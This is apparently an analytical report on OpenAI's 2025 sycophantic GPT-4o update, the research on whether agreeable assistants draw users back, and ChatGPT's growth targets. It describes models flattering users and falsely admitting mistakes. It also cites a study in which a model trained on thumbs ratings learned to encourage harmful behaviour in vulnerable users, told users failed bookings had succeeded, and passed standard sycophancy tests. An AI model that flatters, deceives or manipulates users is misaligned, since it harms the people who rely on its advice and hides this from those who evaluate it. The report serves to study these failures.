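The example also shows why testing each change separately can miss the problem. Suppose the new memory feature lets the flattering answer mention the user's past successes, which raises its feedback score from 8 to 10. The candid answer still wins if only one change is made, by 8 to 6 with memory but no weight on feedback, and by 6.8 to 6.6 with a 30% weight on feedback but no memory. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. OpenAI said it had tested its changes individually and each had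 looked beneficial. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this effect was broad.

Thumbs ratings are especially likely to reward flattery because the person rating the answer is usually the one who asked the question. Interconnects suggests that this overlap probably causes sycophancy, though it calls the subject understudied. Unlike a stranger comparing two answers, someone who has just described their own business plan has a stake in hearing that it is good.

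Hill and Valentino-DeVries report the same diagnosis, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It has not published the weights it used, said what the primary signal measures, or released results from retraining the model without the thumbs data. It's also unclear how new it was to use thumbs data as a reward signal. OpenAI described thumbs feedback as a normal part of shaping its models in its first post, but called the reward signal an addition in its second. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using the data this way for the first time, after collecting it for years.

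### How HH passed its tests

At the time, OpenAI checked a new version of ChatGPT in four ways before releasing it:

- **Offline evaluations** ran the model on prepared questions to measure its math, coding, conversation and personality.
- **Safety evaluations** mostly tested whether malicious users could get harmful help from it, though they also covered questions about suicide and health.
- **Spot checks**, which staff called "vibe checks", had experienced model designers talk to it and judge how it behaved.
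- **A/B tests** gave it to a small number of users and measured their thumbs ratings, their preferences between paired answers, and their usage patterns.

None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases specifically measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec already discouraged it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance, but the company had not made that work part of its release process. Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

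Engineers built many candidates for the April update and kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a candidate called HH stood out in the A/B test. Four employees told them that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Neither they nor OpenAI disclosed how large the increase was or how long the test lasted.

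The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, disagreed with the numbers. One member said HH felt off to the team because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI described a vaguer warning, saying that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but didn't name it in the formal review. Overruling testers who specifically warned of flattery would be a more serious failure than overruling testers who could only say that something felt wrong. OpenAI therefore has a reason to present the warning as vague, and outsiders can't see the Slack messages.

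OpenAI had no measurement that could have detected the problem the designers sensed in the update, so the good results it did have were weak evidence about whether the designers were right. Given those results, OpenAI could still reasonably have hesitated to block an update over a few people's dislike of its style, since professional designers don't always know what users want.

The A/B test was also a poor check on this training change. OpenAI had trained HH partly on thumbs ratings, then used thumbs ratings to help judge whether users liked the result. Flattery that got a thumbs-up in training would probably get one in the test too. OpenAI needed a measure that didn't depend on users' immediate approval, such as an expert's assessment of whether ChatGPT's advice was sound.

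OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o because of the "positive signals" from users in the trial. It later said that the release was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to its testers.

People who tried HH liked it, but many users complained after the release. One explanation is that flattery is pleasant at first but becomes irritating with repetition. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The complaints may also have come from users who weren't typical, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute them to ChatGPT's "most vocal users". OpenAI has not said whether ordinary users rated HH worse after the release or returned less often.

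### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI rolled HH back to GG, the March version, which was also flattering. OpenAI told users that the restored model was "more balanced". But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI didn't go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at math, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the most obvious flattery but left a milder form in place for hundreds of millions of people.

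If the thumbs signal was new in HH, OpenAI's explanation can account for why HH was worse than GG, but not for why GG was already too flattering. In March, before HH existed, Altman and other executives had also received strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Something in earlier training must have contributed, but OpenAI doesn't identify it in either of its posts.

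### Approval, return visits and motive

OpenAI admits that it let users' approval outweigh its own experts' judgment of ChatGPT's behavior when it released the update, and this is the best-documented case of it doing so. The evidence that return visits also influenced the decision is good but less direct, because it comes from reporters citing four unnamed employees. In its own post, OpenAI says only that it looked at "usage patterns".

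If the employees are right, HH is an example of the weakness in return rate discussed earlier. Users were more likely to return daily to a version that OpenAI soon judged to be worse for them. Yet in August 2025 OpenAI still described return visits as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Because OpenAI withdrew HH within days, it doesn't show that return over several months would be equally misleading.

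None of the three accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI set out to make ChatGPT flattering. The company's written rules discouraged flattery, and its explanation requires only that staff rewarded approval without measuring what users were approving of. But a researcher had already described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back "presented risks", and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

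The evidence doesn't show that revenue was the motive either. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters say that staff discussed subscriptions when deciding to release HH, and ChatGPT had no advertising at the time. Revenue might still have mattered indirectly, because OpenAI's product team had made return rate an important measure and the company expects repeated use to lead to subscriptions. An outsider would need the documents that staff used to choose between HH and the other candidate versions to establish that link, including any estimate of how much revenue a higher return rate would bring.

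The withdrawal is some evidence that OpenAI cared about more than how many users returned each day, because otherwise it would have kept HH at least until that number fell. But HH had become a public embarrassment, which gave OpenAI another reason to act quickly. GG's flattery was less conspicuous, and OpenAI accepted it for the sake of other improvements.

### Which promised reforms did OpenAI carry out?

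In its two posts, OpenAI promised to:

- test for sycophancy before releasing a model;
- treat behavior problems, including personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good;
- give more weight to spot checks;
- give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collects and uses feedback;
- let volunteers try some updates first, in an "alpha" phase;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
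- let users choose between several default personalities.

OpenAI made its clearest progress against sycophancy in August 2025, with GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, describes a sycophancy score that OpenAI used as a reward signal, so training now discouraged flattery directly. GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 on a fixed set of test messages, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

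These are OpenAI's own measurements, but outside research on related behavior is consistent with them. A study by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London also found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o.

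OpenAI has published less about sycophancy since then. It reports no sycophancy score among the safety results in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) or *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August report on an update to ChatGPT's default models. The company may still run the test internally. But OpenAI deliberately made GPT-5.1 Instant "more conversational" than the model before it, and outsiders can't tell from these reports whether it was also more flattering.

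After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance, which it had been researching before the update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the default model of August 2025 gave acceptable answers in 51% of deliberately difficult cases, and the October version in 98%. OpenAI had released the August version before these tests existed, but by November they were part of its standard review. On the version of the test used in November, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 94.5% and the October model 98.6%. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant anyway, disclosed the decline, and said it was investigating.

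That disclosure is consistent with the promise to explain limitations. OpenAI also kept its promise to offer several personalities. The system cards contain no evidence that it ran an alpha phase or gave more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI still trained at least one part of the product on users' preferences. GPT-5's router, which chooses the model that answers each request, learned partly from how often users preferred each response.

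The promise to block launches is the hardest to check, because system cards accompany models that OpenAI releases, not those it holds back. The August 2026 update, however, involved a conflict similar to the one over HH. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke OpenAI's policies, compared with 3.3% for the previous default model. OpenAI called the increase statistically significant. It released the model after online experiments showed no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

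OpenAI had a better reason to trust its online results in August 2026 than in April 2025, because it looked for harmful answers directly instead of measuring whether users liked the model. The simulated users were also deliberately difficult, so the tripled rate doesn't reflect normal use. But as OpenAI had acknowledged in its GPT-5.1 report, such measurements have wide margins of error. Harmful answers are rare and A/B tests are relatively small, so an online experiment could easily miss a real increase.

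## Do people return more to an assistant that agrees with them?

People say they would return to an assistant that takes their side, and a small majority choose it over less agreeable ones. It is unknown whether they keep using it for months. The longest trials discussed here lasted four weeks, and the researchers paid the participants.

Studies of this question measure different things. A **stated intention** is a person's prediction of whether they will use the assistant again. A **short-term preference** is a rating or choice they make soon after trying it. **Retention** is whether they are still using it months later. Suppose Anna tells an assistant about a quarrel, it agrees with her, and she rates her chance of using it again as six out of seven. The next day she tries a blunter assistant and prefers the first one. A few months later she cancels her subscription to the first one because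 its advice kept turning out badly. A study of intentions or preferences would show that she favored the first assistant, but not that she later cancelled.

### What raters reward

The early research studied the people who rate answers for training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) begins by showing that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

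The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, in which people had marked the better answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. A statistical model estimated how much each feature mattered when the others stayed the same:

probability that answer A wins = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

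Each φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that raters seem to give that feature, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of winning. But raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, enough to raise an even chance to 56%.

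When Sharma and colleagues selected answers using Claude 2's preference model, which predicts raters' judgments, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The selected answers were more truthful when the researchers first gave the model a conversation in which the user asked for the truth.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined this explanation with three datasets and reached a narrower conclusion. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Ratings can therefore push a model toward agreement on some subjects even if raters have no general taste for flattery. These datasets record short-term preferences between answers, not whether people came back to the assistant.

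### When users supply the reward

Training on user ratings carries another risk, because the model can learn which kinds of user reward which kinds of answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this five months before OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update that it had trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

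The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the model to produce more of what got a thumbs-up, collected new conversations, and repeated the process. In one setting, simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful behavior such as drug use, and within a few rounds the model was encouraging them. In another, a booking tool failed and the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded.

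The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from cues in their descriptions. It gave them harmful encouragement while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Averages can easily hide such behavior. Suppose the approval rate rises from 50% to 90% among a vulnerable 2% of users and stays the same among everyone else. Overall approval rises by 0.8 percentage points. In an A/B test, that would look like a modest improvement, and the staff running the test would have no reason to suspect harm.

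The users in the experiment were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The experiment shows that training on thumbs ratings can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it, but not how many ChatGPT users would or whether OpenAI's training has had this effect.

### Agreement and the intention to return

The best-known evidence on whether people return more to an assistant that agrees with them comes from a study of personal advice, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2025, then published it in *Science* in 2026 under the same title, with another experiment added.

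The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On everyday requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average. This appears to mean 48 percentage points, since the researchers plot each model's difference from the human rate, and would put the models at about 87%. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

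The 87% endorsement rate for everyday advice covers only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's conduct, which were 885 of 3,027 for a typical model. The models may have avoided taking sides in many of the rest, so the rate doesn't mean they endorsed nearly everyone who asked.

Three experiments then tested how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a written dilemma and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table gives the effect of a supportive reply compared with a critical one, in points on 1-to-7 scales.

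| Rating | First written experiment (804 people) | Second written experiment (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the supportive assistant more. In the live chat, their trust in its competence was 8% higher and their trust in its integrity 9% higher. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those with the supportive assistant apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those with the critical one.

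In the second written experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. That raised the likelihood of returning by 0.67 points, less than the 0.96-point increase from agreement.

In the live chat, people who used the agreeing assistant rated their willingness to use it again 13% higher than those who used the critical one, which implies a score of about 5.3 out of 7 compared with 4.7. People were therefore fairly willing to return even to an assistant that had told them they were wrong. The critical version was unusually harsh, because it was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the 0.61-point difference may therefore reflect dislike of being condemned rather than a preference for agreement over a balanced reply. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a neutral version, partly because people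 often took neutral replies as approval.

The article's summary describes sycophancy as a feature that "drives engagement". That claim goes further than the experiments, in which participants said once, after a single reply or conversation, whether they expected to use the assistant again.

### Against a neutral assistant

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included the missing comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They used GPT-4o to build a sycophantic assistant, a challenging one that questioned the user's reasoning, and a neutral one. They made the neutral assistant by running each reply through the model a second time to remove validating language.

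In one experiment, 500 people had a conversation with each of three unlabelled assistants and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. This is good evidence of a short-term preference for agreement, but each conversation had only three exchanges, and 45% of people preferred an assistant that didn't flatter them.

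In a longer trial, 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations with one of the assistants over three weeks or were not assigned an assistant. The sycophantic group felt more understood than the neutral group from the start, and the difference grew. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the assistant as from friends and family. Their preference for friends and family over the assistant was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale, a small effect. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70).

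The sycophantic and neutral assistants did not differ significantly in their effects on how much time people spent with others, how understood they felt by other people, their intellectual humility, or their emotional wellbeing.

The trial's dropout rate is also a rough measure of whether people actually return. About 16% of those using an assistant did not complete all 12 conversations, with no significant difference among the three versions. This is only weak evidence that agreement doesn't affect retention. Participants earned a bonus for finishing, so many would have continued with an assistant they disliked. If the groups were about equal in size, the researchers could also easily have missed a difference of less than eight percentage points.

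### Does the appeal last?

People can become more attached to an assistant even as they tire of its charm. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to create five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly. The friendly versions joked, displayed emotion and talked as though they were building a relationship with the user.

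After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the reserved versions rose by 0.19. If both trends continued, the reserved versions would catch up after about 12 more sessions, though nobody in the trial had that many. People never rated the friendly versions as significantly more helpful.

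Users' attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. They became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness rose faster with the friendly versions. Those versions also raised interest in future AI companionship by about 6 points out of 100. Overall, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person develops this pattern for every 23 who use a friendly version instead of a reserved one. A company that judged its assistant by return visits could therefore see good results even as users enjoyed it less.

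The researchers varied friendliness rather than agreement, and a friendly assistant can still tell someone that they are wrong. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the appeal of agreement did not decline in the same way. This may be because support for each new decision stays relevant to the user, while an assistant's jokes and confessions become familiar.

Repeated use can also change how people see an assistant. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a Google DeepMind chatbot for five days. Some used a version that remembered earlier conversations or knew their survey answers, and others used one with no personal information. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed came mainly from repeated use rather than personalization. If OpenAI improved ChatGPT's memory and users then grew closer to it,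 the company would need a comparison group to know whether memory was responsible.

### What would settle the question

An A/B test of a slightly more agreeable assistant would answer this directly by counting how many users in each group were still active after six months. If 60% of one group and 61% of the other remained, reliably detecting the difference would take about 37,000 people per group, far more than any of these trials had. Yet among 50 million subscribers paying $20 a month, one percentage point is worth $10 million a month, so academic trials could miss an effect that matters a great deal to OpenAI.

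OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update came closest to testing whether people return more to an assistant that agrees with them, but the company has not published the results. Independent researchers have few other ways to answer the question. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that controlled trials of AI use typically last weeks, while field studies can follow people for longer but can't establish causes.

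Experience at other technology companies suggests that a short test gives useful but incomplete information. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that industry participants broadly agree it is often hard to find a better predictor of a long-run outcome than the same outcome measured over a short period. If more people return in the first month, more will probably return later. But the size of an effect can change substantially. When the music service Pandora varied how many ads listeners heard, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

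### Training on later outcomes

If immediate approval rewards the wrong answers, developers could wait to collect ratings until users know how the advice turned out. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a developer who used ratings from the twentieth conversation instead of the first would have found that friendliness had about 60% less effect on how engaging users found the assistant.

Waiting to see how advice turns out is slow, and many users would never report back. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the outcome instead. The system generates an account of what might happen after a user follows the advice, and an evaluator reads it before scoring the answer. In three simulated consulting tasks and in experiments with people, this method served users' interests significantly better than training on immediate feedback, and user satisfaction stayed high.

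When the user asks whether to put their savings into a cereal café, an evaluator might give the flattering answer 9 points if the café succeeds and 2 if it fails, and the candid answer 5 if it succeeds and 9 if it fails. If the simulated café fails 70% of the time, the flattering answer averages 4.1 points and the candid one 7.8. But if it fails less than about 36% of the time, the flattering answer scores higher, so an overoptimistic simulation would bring back the original problem.

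*RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages, as they often do with personal advice. A simulation can more easily estimate how often new cafés fail than how a particular sister will respond to an apology.

Williams and colleagues also tried screening the training data by having a second model remove harmful conversations. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead started talking users out of making the booking. Adding standard safety examples helped little, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data.

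Letting users choose a style, as OpenAI did with the personality settings it introduced after the GPT-4o update, probably won't solve the problem either. In the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, most people picked the sycophantic assistant after trying the alternatives.

### How sycophantic is ChatGPT now?

Published sycophancy scores lag behind the models people use. Cheng and colleagues finished testing GPT-4o and GPT-5 in August 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced both as ChatGPT's default. OpenAI's test showed a large improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but the later safety reports discussed above give no comparable score. Transluce's encouraging result for GPT-5.6 Sol concerns more extreme behavior than siding with someone in a family quarrel.

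ChatGPT could also score low on a sycophancy test and still be sycophantic toward a small group of users. Williams and colleagues ran standard sycophancy tests on the model that had learned to encourage only the vulnerable 2% of its users, and it scored no worse than before the training. To detect this, OpenAI would have to test ChatGPT with simulated users who differ in how dependent they are on it, and report the results for each group separately.

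## What growth targets did OpenAI set, and what happened to usage?

OpenAI had at least two internal targets for ChatGPT's user numbers in 2025. It wanted 1 billion weekly users by the end of the year, which it reached about seven months late. In October it also set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the same date, and it has not said whether it succeeded. ChatGPT has grown mainly by attracting more people. Each person also sends more messages than in 2024, but outside estimates for 2025 don't show a similar rise in visits or minutes.

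Most of what the public knows about these goals comes from reporters, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Date | Goal or claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI starts measuring how often people use ChatGPT | Turley, in an on-the-record interview |
| 2025 | 1 billion weekly users by the end of the year | Unnamed people, in press reports |
| October 2025 | 5% more daily users by the end of the year | An internal memo, in a report based on unnamed employees |
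| December 2025 | "Better use of user signals" | An Altman memo that reporters quoted |
| February 2026 | Growth of more than 10% a month | An Altman message that reporters described |

### How OpenAI began to measure use

Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. The decision to hire it was controversial because until then researchers had cared mainly about whether a demonstration impressed people. Turley recalled colleagues asking why it would matter "if people use the thing or not".

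Two years later, OpenAI counted return rate in favor of HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o that users in a trial came back to more often.

Turley's account shows that OpenAI could pursue daily use, but not that it did, since any company that runs a popular service needs to know how many people use it, if only to plan how many chips to rent. A numerical target is better evidence of what OpenAI was trying to achieve.

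### Code Orange and the 5% goal

Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees in October 2025. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack as their source for this. Turley's message linked to a memo of goals, including increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

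There are two ways to reach such a goal, because

daily users = weekly users × average days of use per week ÷ 7.

Suppose 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, on an average of 3.5 days each. That makes 400 million daily users, so the goal is 420 million. OpenAI could reach it without breaking its promise about time spent, either by attracting 40 million more weekly users with the same habits or by persuading existing users to open ChatGPT on one extra day about every six weeks.

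A 5% increase was modest by ChatGPT's standards. Weekly users rose from 800 million in October to 900 million in February, and at that pace new users alone would have added 5% in about two months. But daily use may already have stopped growing. Grant reports in *ChatGPT hits a soft patch* that ChatGPT had slightly fewer daily users worldwide in the autumn than on 10 September, according to Apptopia, which estimates app use from a panel of more than 15 million people. If Apptopia's estimate is right, OpenAI was trying to restart growth.

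Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI met the goal. OpenAI publishes a weekly user count but no daily or monthly one, according to TechnologyChecker's *ChatGPT Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). Similarweb, which estimates website traffic, found that visits to ChatGPT's site fell in both November and December. This is weak evidence that OpenAI fell short, because the figures leave out the app and December includes the holidays.

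Turley's explanation for the slowdown is also uncertain. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, but Grant, in *ChatGPT slowdown; maybe they should have deployed a Vibe Nano Banana?*, says use weakened from mid-September. By then, Google's Nano Banana image generator had attracted many people to its Gemini app. Users who disliked GPT-5 might have taken a few weeks to leave, so both explanations could be partly true.

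If managers believe that safety changes to a model drove users away, they have a reason to undo some of them. In November, a month after the Code Orange, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it had deliberately made "more conversational" and which did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's test for emotional reliance. No public evidence connects the two events, and OpenAI had probably begun work on the model before October.

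Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told them the company was building ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals". She also repeated the company's position that return visits show that ChatGPT is useful. In the statement they quote, she doesn't dispute the 5% goal.

"Healthy engagement" would be a meaningful aim if OpenAI measured whether the engagement was healthy. For example, it could exclude people who show signs of emotional reliance from its count of daily users, or require that the number of such people not rise. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the 5% goal had such a condition.

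### The code red memo

On 1 December 2025 Altman declared a "code red". OpenAI ranks priorities by color, with red above orange, according to Search Engine Journal. *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (Bloomberg, 2025) reports, citing people familiar with the memo, that he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and asked staff to delay projects including AI agents and advertising. Altman also encouraged staff to transfer temporarily to ChatGPT and planned a daily call for those responsible for improving it.

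OpenAI publicly confirmed the code red. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, called it a way to "marshal resources in one particular area" (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025, *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*). OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told a conference that the aim was to improve the models faster in areas of focus (Fortune, 2025). Turley said publicly that his team wanted to keep growing ChatGPT and make it "more intuitive and personal" (Search Engine Land, *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*).

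Most of the improvements Altman listed have little to do with flattery. He wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable, more customized and able to answer more kinds of question. According to NDTV, he also wanted better images and better "model behavior", a broad term that could cover almost any aspect of how the assistant talks.

Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" in training, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. They explain that these signals include one-click feedback from users, as opposed to professional assessments of ChatGPT's answers. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had partly blamed such feedback for HH's flattery.

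Schechner and colleagues add that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this kind of training and could now benefit from it. Relying on user feedback had greatly increased the number of daily active users shown on internal dashboards. A person who had worked on GPT-4o told them the increase was "not a small, statistically significant bump, but like a 'wow' bump".

This is the clearest public evidence that OpenAI's leaders saw training on users' approval as a way to increase daily use, but it has two weaknesses. The "wow" comes from one unnamed person, with no figure or time period, and only the phrase about user signals is Altman's. "Better use" could mean giving more weight to the thumbs-up button or filtering out ratings that reward flattery. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI weighted its reward signals before and after the memo.

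OpenAI may have turned to user feedback partly because making ChatGPT more intelligent no longer increased its use. An employee told The Information that in earlier years use surged after every big upgrade. Several employees said that in 2025 smarter models didn't seem to matter to most users. Someone who wants a recipe or a polite email gets little from a model that is better at advanced mathematics. A company in that position has to find growth elsewhere, which could come from a more appealing personality, speed, images or memory.

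Altman put growth in usage ahead of early advertising revenue when he delayed ads. The delay was short, as OpenAI announced its advertising test on 16 January and planned to end the code red later that month, after eight weeks. Growth in usage also supports advertising, because a larger audience is worth more to advertisers.

### The late billion

OpenAI had wanted ChatGPT to reach 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026, citing unnamed people (summarized in Business Standard's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns*, 2026). ChatGPT was still just short of that number on 29 July, according to internal figures reported by The Information (relayed in IT之家's *消息称OpenAI ChatGPT周活用户即将破10亿，但较预期晚了半年*, 2026). Two days later OpenAI announced more than a billion active users, but that count included other products. The Express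 Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives the missed deadline as early 2026, which may be a looser description of the same goal.

The public figures show how sharply growth slowed. The last column gives the average monthly growth since the previous row.

| Date | Weekly users | Monthly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Late August 2024 | 200 million | |
| 20 February 2025 | 400 million | 13% |
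| End of July 2025 | 700 million | 11% |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 4% |
| End of July 2026 | 1 billion | 2% |
| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion | 10% |

The first two figures appear in Willison (2024) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap Says Company Reaches 400 Million Weekly Active Users*. All the figures are round, and OpenAI often says "more than", so the growth rates are approximate. If the true July figure was well above a billion, the jump in August and September 2026 was smaller than it looks.

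On 6 February 2026, during the slow period, Altman told employees on Slack that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, CNBC reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* and Business Today (2026) repeat the claim without specifying whether he meant users, visits or messages. If he meant weekly users and the pace had continued, ChatGPT would have passed 1 billion around the start of April and had about 1.45 billion by the end of July.

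Altman may have been describing a single good month. According to Grant, daily use also stalled between mid-December 2024 and mid-January 2025 and then recovered. In most years, comparing early February with the holidays would make growth look rapid. A claim about one month's growth, made to employees after a stressful winter, is weak evidence that the code red worked.

IT之家 attributes the overall delay to competition from Gemini and Claude and to the poor reception of GPT-5. Saturation probably contributed too. By mid-2025, 30% of internet users in high-income countries already used ChatGPT every week, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025).

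In March 2026, OpenAI began to focus more on customers for products other than its chatbot. Its leaders reportedly told staff to abandon "side quests" and concentrate on coding agents and business tools (The Daily Upside, *OpenAI Doubles Agentic User Base as Cheaper Chinese Models Threaten US Dominance*). The internal targets reporters have described since then are mostly about sales.

### More people, and more messages from each

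The best data on how people use ChatGPT comes from OpenAI's records. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counted every message sent on consumer plans and used a language model to sort a sample of about 1.1 million by purpose. Six of the seven authors worked at OpenAI, including Zoë Hitzig, who later resigned over advertising.

| Messages per day | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
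|---|---|---|---|
| For work | 213 million | 716 million | 3.4 times |
| Not for work | 238 million | 1,911 million | 8 times |
| Total | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |

Weekly users grew about 3.5-fold over nearly the same period, from 200 million in August 2024 to 700 million in July 2025, so messages per user must have risen by about two thirds. On a logarithmic scale, new users account for about 70% of the growth in messages, and heavier use for about 30%. The real share from new users is likely somewhat higher, because the message comparison starts in June 2024, when ChatGPT probably had fewer than 200 million weekly users.

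Even after this increase, use was light. In July 2025, 700 million people sent 18 billion messages a week, an average of fewer than four a day per person.

Chatterji and colleagues also followed groups of users who had signed up in the same quarter. People who joined earlier sent more messages, and messages per active user grew within every group. The researchers credit better models and users gradually finding new things to do with ChatGPT. Messages per active user can also rise simply because light users leave.

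OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after joining, but this figure covers only about six weeks' worth of new users. The paper follows a 0.1% sample of accounts created from 15 October 2025 onward until 31 May 2026, so only people who joined by the end of November could have reached six months. These people joined just before the code red, and some of the increase may come from changes OpenAI made to the product that winter. Some may also come from seasonal differences between December and May. The same users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried, which supports the idea that they were finding new uses.

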